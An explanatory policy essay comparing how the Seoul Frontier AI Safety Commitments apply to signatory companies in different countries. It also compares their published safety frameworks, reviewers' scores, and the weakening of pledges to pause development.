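# Do identical voluntary AI safety pledges mean the same thing across legal systems?

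## What did the companies promise, and which words did the text leave open?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments in the field, are voluntary promises about the most capable AI models. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Each company promised to publish a document explaining how it would measure and limit severe risks from its models, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not bring within those limits. The original sixteen came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, and four more companies had joined by February 2025.

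In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the UK government press release that announced the commitments, then prime minister Rishi Sunak described the companies as "all agreeing to the same commitments on AI safety". The companies did agree to the same wording, but it is much less clear that they took on the same duties. They answer to different regulators, under laws that give a public promise different weight, and several clauses refer to things that differ between signatories, such as a company's own government.

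People already use the Seoul commitments as a common standard. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published the promised document. A group of governments and companies that signed a new declaration in Paris in November 2026 named the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A tally of kept and broken promises assumes that every company promised the same thing. If a company in California has to take a new step to keep a clause, while a company in Beijing keeps it by doing what its regulator already required, the tally treats different commitments as equivalent.

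### Who signed, and by when

Britain and South Korea convened the summit and announced the commitments, but neither government is a signatory. The names are these, sorted by the country where each organisation has its headquarters:

| Headquarters | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
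| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

More than half of the first sixteen companies were American. Only one was Chinese, although the people who drew up the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Four more joined later. The UK government's official publication page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions them only in an update about "additional organisations", but MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them.

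Signatories were to publish their documents "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", which opened in Paris on Monday, 10 February 2025. The British government had added four late joiners to the list the Friday before, and the text contains no separate deadline for them. Amazon therefore had nearly nine months to publish, while MiniMax, one of the late joiners, had three days, going by the date of the listing.

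### Three outcomes, eight commitments

Each signatory promised first of all to produce a safety framework, a document setting out how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that a framework should also justify why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Companies give the document different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Seoul text has eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a full copy under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

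Five of the eight commitments fall under the outcome that companies identify, assess and manage risks. Under commitment I, companies assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before release and "as appropriate" before and during training. Under commitment II, each company promises to set out "thresholds at which severe risks", if not "adequately mitigated", "would be deemed intolerable". METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, quotes an example from Anthropic in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that example, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it then needs stronger protection.

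Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, from changing a model's behaviour to guarding its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run). Under commitment IV, they promise, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the summit's scientific report, welcomed this promise in particular in the British press release. Under commitment V, companies keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

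Under VI, the only commitment in the accountability outcome, companies adhere to I–V and assign people the roles and resources to do so. The last two commitments concern openness. Under VII, companies provide "public transparency" about how they carry out the rest, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details they withhold on those grounds with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Under VIII, they explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework. The signatories also affirmed a set of current good practices outside the numbered list, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses.

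A company promises to stop only if risks stay above thresholds that it sets itself. It may never reach them if it sets them high, and the promise has no trigger if it sets none. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, so some companies published frameworks without them.

On one reading, a sentence near the top of the text further weakens the promise to stop. The signatories said that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", and that they would publicly give reasons when this happened. Anthropic has often used this kind of freedom. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's framework from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Zhang and colleagues report that in the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when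 safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems (the difficulty of holding back alone while competitors carry on).

The parenthesis suggests that Anthropic did not go back on commitment IV, or at least not simply by making the change, because paragraph IV is one of the "approaches" that may evolve and Anthropic gave a reason in public. However, the signatories refer to I–V throughout as "commitments" and undertake in VI to adhere to them, which would be an odd promise if each company could rewrite them at will. Still, the parenthesis is hard to dismiss. If it means what it appears to mean, a company may withdraw its promise to stop, but it must announce and explain the withdrawal.

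The scope of the whole text is similarly loose. It covers only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read strictly, only a handful of developers have such a model at any one time, and a signatory that falls behind has no model covered by the commitments until it catches up. Samsung and Nvidia, which are mainly hardware companies, could argue that they have no such model, and so could most of the smaller developers on the list. The definition also sets no date for the comparison. A model that was at the frontier in May 2024 is nowhere near it now, and the text leaves unclear whether the commitments still apply to that model.

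### Three kinds of open wording

Three kinds of wording in the text leave room for different conduct, and each kind varies for a different reason.

Some of the open words are pointing words, which refer to different things for different signatories. The clearest example is "home governments", which the text defines as "the government of the country in which the organisation is headquartered". It occurs in commitments I, II and VII. In commitment II, thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party", so the relevant agreements also depend on where a company is headquartered. The term isn't vague, because the location of a company's headquarters determines which government it refers to. If a company moved its headquarters abroad, its commitments would refer to a new government even though the text stayed the same.

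Some words in the commitments leave a choice to the company. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the numbered commitments (twice in I, once in II and once in VII). "If at all", in VIII, leaves even more discretion, since a company could satisfy that commitment by explaining that no outsider is involved. Companies "will" set out thresholds, but the thresholds only "should" take in input from governments and align with international agreements.

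Other words in the Seoul text call for judgement, such as "severe", "intolerable", "adequately", "trusted" and "sufficient". Someone at the company decides whether a case falls under them. The text gives no figures to define these words, though the drafters could have used them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, take an AI catastrophe to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they note that this is consistent with both the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and a Californian statute.

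Companies kept the open wording in the frameworks they then wrote. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Several large developers have since published fuller versions, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and a clear statement of who had the authority to decide.

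There is a decent case for drafting loosely. The signatories cited "the evolving state of the science", and nobody in 2024 knew how to measure most of these risks well. Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason. The pointing words probably also made a joint text possible, since it is hard to imagine Zhipu signing a clause that named the United States government as its adviser, or Anthropic signing one that named China's. But loose wording also makes the pledges harder to check. An outsider can find out which government a company approached, but it is much harder to find out whether the company was right to think an approach inappropriate.

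Readers can fill the gaps without noticing. Wilhelm (2025) writes in *AI Policy Corner*, a short guide to the commitments, that multiple stakeholders "are expected to collaboratively identify unacceptable levels of risk". This is a natural reading of commitment II, but the actual promise is weaker because the company sets the level and takes advice as it sees fit.

Only the pointing words tie a company's duties to its country by definition. Words of judgement can produce just as much variety among companies in the same country. OpenAI and Meta have the same home government and are both subject to American law, so that law doesn't explain why their thresholds differ. METR's excerpts show OpenAI setting thresholds where a capability could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm", while Meta's depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that makes an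 attack somewhat easier, without being essential to it, could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

### One clause, four governments

Under Commitment II, companies should define their thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". The phrase "respective home governments" refers to a different government for each of these four signatories: the United States for Anthropic, in San Francisco; France for Mistral AI, a model developer in Paris; the United Arab Emirates for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; and China for Zhipu, a model developer in Beijing.

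The text specifies only the government, so each company has to decide which office to contact. Zhang and colleagues quote a promise in Anthropic's framework to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need more than a given level of security, which hints at how the company understood the text. Notifying a government that a model has reached a threshold is less than asking it where the threshold should be, so this promise would not by itself meet commitment II. Google DeepMind, also part of an American company, promised to inform "appropriate government authorities", without even specifying the country.

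A company's home government is that of a "country", so Mistral's is the French government, not the European Union. But the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models there, and companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. On a literal reading, then, Mistral should seek advice from the French government about thresholds that the AI Office will review.

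For Zhipu, the obvious office is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Zhang and colleagues explain that, under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services that can influence public opinion must register their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Zhipu would therefore be taking "input" from a body whose approval its public services already need, so "as appropriate" gives it less choice than it gives Anthropic. For G42, the definition refers to the federal government of the UAE, but the text doesn't specify which part.

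The phrase about international agreements also divides the four. Governments have signed several joint texts on AI in recent years, and the memberships differ:

| Text | United States (Anthropic) | France (Mistral AI) | UAE (G42) | China (Zhipu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | signed | signed | no | no |
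| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | signed | signed | signed | no |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | no | signed | no | no |

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* lists all four governments as attendees at Bletchley, the first meeting in the series. Every government there signed the summit's non-binding declaration, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories of the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

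The ministerial statement bears most directly on commitment II. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) explains that 27 nations and the EU used the statement to set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. A company from one of those countries could be expected to follow that work and adjust its own thresholds accordingly. The wording of commitment II creates no such expectation for Zhipu, because China did not sign the statement.

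At the Paris summit of February 2025, France and China both signed the closing statement while the United States and Britain refused, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, so the pattern isn't simply China against the rest. A year later in Delhi, the White House official Michael Kratsios said, as TIME quoted him, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The list of agreements relevant to Anthropic therefore depends on who governs in Washington. Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, but its home government did not, so under commitment II the declaration has no bearing on Anthropic's thresholds. It does count for Mistral, which also signed, because France signed too.

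All this assumes that a declaration is an "agreement" and that a government that signs one is a "party" to it. A lawyer might well object, because "party" usually means a state bound by a treaty, and every text in the table is non-binding. If only binding treaties count, the relevant agreements would probably be arms-control treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, to which all four states belong, and most of the difference between the four companies would disappear. The Seoul text doesn't define either word, so how much its meaning varies between countries depends partly on which reading each company chooses.

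### Sense, application and force

The example shows that "do the words mean the same thing?" combines three questions, which can have different answers.

The *sense* of a promise is what its words say, its *application* is what those words require of a given firm in its setting, and its *force* is what follows if the firm breaks them. In commitment II, "home governments" has the same sense for every company because the text expressly defines it. Its application differs, since Anthropic would take advice from the US government and Zhipu from the Chinese government. If both companies ignored their governments when setting thresholds, the Seoul text would attach no consequence for either. But Zhipu depends on a regulator's approval to launch its public services, and that regulator has its own ways to respond.

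In law, a voluntary commitment is a promise that no statute required the company to make and that does not by itself create a duty a court would enforce. In most legal systems, a promise can become a binding contract only if the people making it intended to be legally bound, and English and American courts generally also look for something given in exchange. The Seoul commitments fit these requirements poorly. The signatories called them voluntary, received nothing specific in return, and did not name anyone to whom they owed performance. The two host governments announced the commitments without becoming parties to them, and there is no inspector, penalty or tribunal to enforce them.

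At the earlier Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly relayed. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given this, the ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

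Still, legislators can give a voluntary promise legal force by copying its content into a statute, and several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected this. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said in the press release that they helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". California has since done this in part. Under its Senate Bill 53, large developers must publish a framework and can face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A sentence written to keep a voluntary promise can therefore expose companies covered by such a law to penalties, but other companies only to criticism.

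### The same text and similar texts

Several other documents resemble the Seoul commitments and are easily confused with them. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments. Singer found "sometimes identical language" in the two texts, but also real differences in substance. Almost none of those companies had signed the Seoul text. Indian and global AI companies also signed a government-sponsored set of voluntary commitments that came out of the Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). TIME reported that these covered matters such as sharing data on how people use AI, and did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on risk.

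The Paris Declaration of November 2026, signed two and a half years after the Seoul commitments, is their closest parallel. Five Seoul signatories, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed it. They undertook, among other things, to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The first phrase depends on standards set outside the text, and the second leaves room for discretion. Sources differ on who signed. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies, whereas *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list.

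A comparison across legal systems can rule out wording as a cause only if the companies signed the same text. Anthropic and Zhipu both signed the Seoul commitments, so any difference in their behaviour under them must come from the setting or the companies themselves. When OpenAI under the Seoul text behaves differently from DeepSeek under the Chinese one, both the wording and the setting differ, and the behaviour alone can't show which made the difference. Only the twenty Seoul signatories, a small group, allow the cleaner comparison. None of the three Chinese companies among them had published a safety framework by the time of Zhang and colleagues' count, so the documents available for comparison come mostly from American companies.

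## How do the published safety frameworks differ?

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover and how they define a threshold, but the most important differences for the Seoul commitments are in what a company has to do once a model crosses a threshold.

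### Six frameworks side by side

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its main approach to severe risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice.

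The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly reflect judgements in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The G42 entries follow G42's own summary of its framework, and the threshold wording for OpenAI and Meta comes from METR's excerpts.

| Company | Risks covered | Threshold | Decision and halt | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
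| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" top research teams' work | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide; firm promise to delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models; a check of procedures about once a year |
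| OpenAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Capability that could "meaningfully increase risk of severe harm" | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group; OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | Input from outside experts; strong external testing |
| Google DeepMind | Manipulation, misalignment and internal use among the additions | Not yet measurable or tiered by risk | Unclear who can halt a release independently of executives | Institute recommends an independent audit |
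| Meta | Loss of control, among others | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Weakened pledge to pause | Institute recommends an audit mechanism |
| xAI | No test data on AI research | "Effectively non-binding" | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision | D− for risk assessment, which includes outside testing |
| G42 | Biological threats and offensive cybersecurity; autonomy and manipulation as possible additions | Capabilities that "require enhanced safeguards due to elevated risks" | Frontier AI Governance Board oversees safety; safeguards rise through four levels | Annual transparency reports |

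For each threshold, Anthropic's policy now sets out both what the company plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two can differ greatly. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be secure enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its safeguards, and report on the results. It could do all of this and still fall short of its own recommendation, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

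Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually specific. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

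In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace constant, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. This is defensible, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting the threshold.

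Anthropic has since decided that it has crossed this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Still, the threshold left a lot to the company's judgement, even though it included a number.

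Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" once it passes this threshold, and any heavily redacted risk report on such a model must go to at least one outside reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. In October 2026 the company went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes.

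The early results show both the value and the limits of external review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that view because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers.

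OpenAI has also publicly applied a threshold to one of its own models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and to stop its leadership from overruling its safety advisers.

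G42's framework has much the same structure as the American ones. The company tests models for dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. G42 built the framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and drew on industry practice, so the approach to severe risk described in its summary has little that is distinctively Emirati. Cohere and Naver have also published frameworks, and Naver's is the only full one from South Korea. Stelling and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, gave Cohere's the lowest score of the twelve.

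### Who has published no framework

The remaining eight signatories have published either nothing of this kind or something narrower. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their status as of December 2025. The Future of Life Institute reviewed two of them in mid-2026, along with two Chinese companies that never signed.

| Company | Headquarters | Seoul signatory | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
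| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No framework, June 2026 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | Yes | No framework, June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No framework, June 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | No | No framework, June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | Yes, joined later | No framework, December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | Yes, joined later | No framework, December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Yes | No framework, December 2025 |
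| Inflection AI | United States | Yes | No framework, December 2025 |
| IBM | United States | Yes | Summary of governance practices, without a framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Yes | Framework for AI that runs on devices |

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, have the same home government and signed on the same day, but only G42 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

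In November 2026 Mistral signed a second pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety (which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration), in which companies promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacked a means of enforcement. The second pledge doesn't make up for Mistral's missing framework, because under commitment II a company should set out its thresholds, and signing either pledge doesn't do that.

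Unlike Mistral and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not make the Seoul pledge, so they did not break it by publishing no safety framework. The missing frameworks are evidence about how Chinese companies disclose, but not about how they keep the pledge.

Some American companies were late too. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories around the February 2025 deadline and gave none of them more than a B−. It found that most had not met every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI as well as Mistral.

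### How outside reviewers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore roughly triple the median score by adopting practices that others in the industry have already put in writing. They would still fall far short of the standard, which the researchers took from older industries.

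How much companies could improve by copying each other varies by subject. In risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks, a framework combining the best existing practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. In risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be under development. If so, thresholds are vague partly because the science is unfinished, which would affect companies in any country.

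These scores measure whether a commitment appears in writing, not how well the company carries it out, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The study appeared in December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that scored 34%. SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, so SaferAI's researchers were scoring some work that their own organisation had advised on. The published reasons for each score at least let readers check for favouritism.

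The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies for its July 2026 index. It used 37 indicators in six domains that range from current harms to governance, and only one of the domains concerns safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Headquarters | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
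| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | D− | No |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | No |
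| Mistral AI | France | F (0.33) | F | No |

Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, but they received a D− in the framework grades, only one step below xAI, which has published one. The Future of Life Institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. The panel apparently gave these companies some credit for rules the state imposes, so the grades cover national regulation as well as the companies' own policies.

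### The promise to pause

Commitment IV is the promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the easiest to follow because the company publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but ties this to two scenarios.

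Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay until its own measures at least match theirs.

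If Anthropic and one careless competitor were level instead, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be safe. The old wording would have required Anthropic to stop. Under the new wording, it would "strongly consider pausing" but could still go ahead. A close race with at least one careless company is a realistic possibility, and Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the change.

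Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If the careful ones stop and the careless ones continue, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

A pause by one company could do little good if a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later, and Anthropic has retained its promise for when it is ahead, which is when a pause would help most. But every leading company can reason the same way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, so a promise that depends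 on "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals may seldom apply.

One defence of the change is that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by a supporter, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to the charge that the company broke its word, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wanted to rely on the promise, because the Seoul text makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless.

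OpenAI introduced its condition earlier, in April 2025. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company might "adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, and links the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI presented the revision as an improvement overall. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the promised changes as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for minimising them, and clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and discloses them.

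The reviewers on the Future of Life Institute's panel were unimpressed by all four companies and described a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in the institute's online summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), saying companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates at least Anthropic's written policy, which still requires the company to explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that explanation relies heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve it.

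Anthropic still delayed its next model to improve its safeguards. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that pre-training would start in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

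In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called these and other steps voluntary and unilateral, so Anthropic acted more cautiously than its written policy clearly required. This counts in the company's favour, but it doesn't restore the promise, because a company that chooses to delay can also choose not to. Amodei wants the field to slow down, but he still regards stopping or pausing AI development as a whole as "both infeasible and undesirable".

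### Does the home country explain the differences?

If home country were the main cause of the differences, companies should resemble others from their own country more than those from elsewhere. Publication rates give some support to this. By December 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine others. If the twelve companies that published had been chosen at random from the twenty, at least nine of them would have been American only about 4% of the time.

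Most of that gap comes from China, however. Without the three Chinese signatories, the others stand at three out of six, and chance alone would produce an American lead of this size about a fifth of the time. Nor do companies from the same country always act alike. The Emirates have G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, South Korea has Naver and Samsung, and even the United States has IBM and Inflection AI on the other side of the line. (These calculations treat the signatories as independent, which they are not, since they copy one another and share advisers.)

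Differences in the quality of safety practices are harder to attribute to a company's home country. In the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, American companies range from 0.65 (xAI) to 2.66 (Anthropic), which covers most of the index's full range. The American average is 1.78 and the Chinese average is 0.74, a gap about half as wide as the one between xAI and Anthropic. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", and notes that the United States, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade.

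A company's country may well matter to its score. Grouping the nine companies by country accounts for about 53% of the variation in their scores (measured by squared distances from the average), while random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. But nine companies are very few, and Mistral is the only company in its group, so it fits that group perfectly.

The five American companies take the top five places in the safety frameworks domain, but they are also the only companies in the index with a framework. The institute did not grade G42, Naver or Cohere, so its grades can't show whether a foreign framework is worse than an American one.

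Stelling and colleagues did include those three, and the results on one criterion, whether each company had a senior executive in charge of risk, show why that helps. Anthropic scored 75%, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. G42, which is Emirati, and Cohere, which is Canadian, therefore did as well as Microsoft and better than most of the American signatories. Cohere did come last overall, but legal tradition is not an obvious explanation, because Canada's legal system and business culture are close to those of the United States.

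The companies' overall scores are more closely related to whether they completed the institute's survey than to their home country. The five companies that completed it all scored higher than the four that did not. For example, Z.ai, a Chinese company that completed the survey, scored above xAI, an American company that did not. Some of this is circular, because completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators and gives the panel more to credit. But the pattern is also consistent with some companies wanting to explain their safety work to outsiders and others not wanting to, whatever their home country.

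Size and resources explain only some of the differences between companies. A small company has fewer people to write a framework and run the tests, which could explain why Inflection AI and 01.AI did not publish one. But Magic, a start-up, did, while IBM, Samsung and Alibaba did not publish a full framework, though they could easily afford to. Anthropic also scores higher than Google DeepMind, whose parent company is far larger.

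Competitive position explains the differences better. The three companies with the highest grades are also the leading developers, and they attract the most scrutiny from regulators, journalists and their own staff. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, months before the Seoul summit, so neither the commitments made there nor the later laws could have prompted them. Companies further behind can argue that they have no frontier model to assess. Position may also explain why four companies weakened their pledges to pause, since they compete directly with one another, and companies that never made a clear pledge had nothing to weaken. But G42, Naver and Cohere published frameworks without leading the field, so a company doesn't have to be at the frontier to publish one.

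Mistral explains its last place differently. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so its customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to build in. It also argued that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone.

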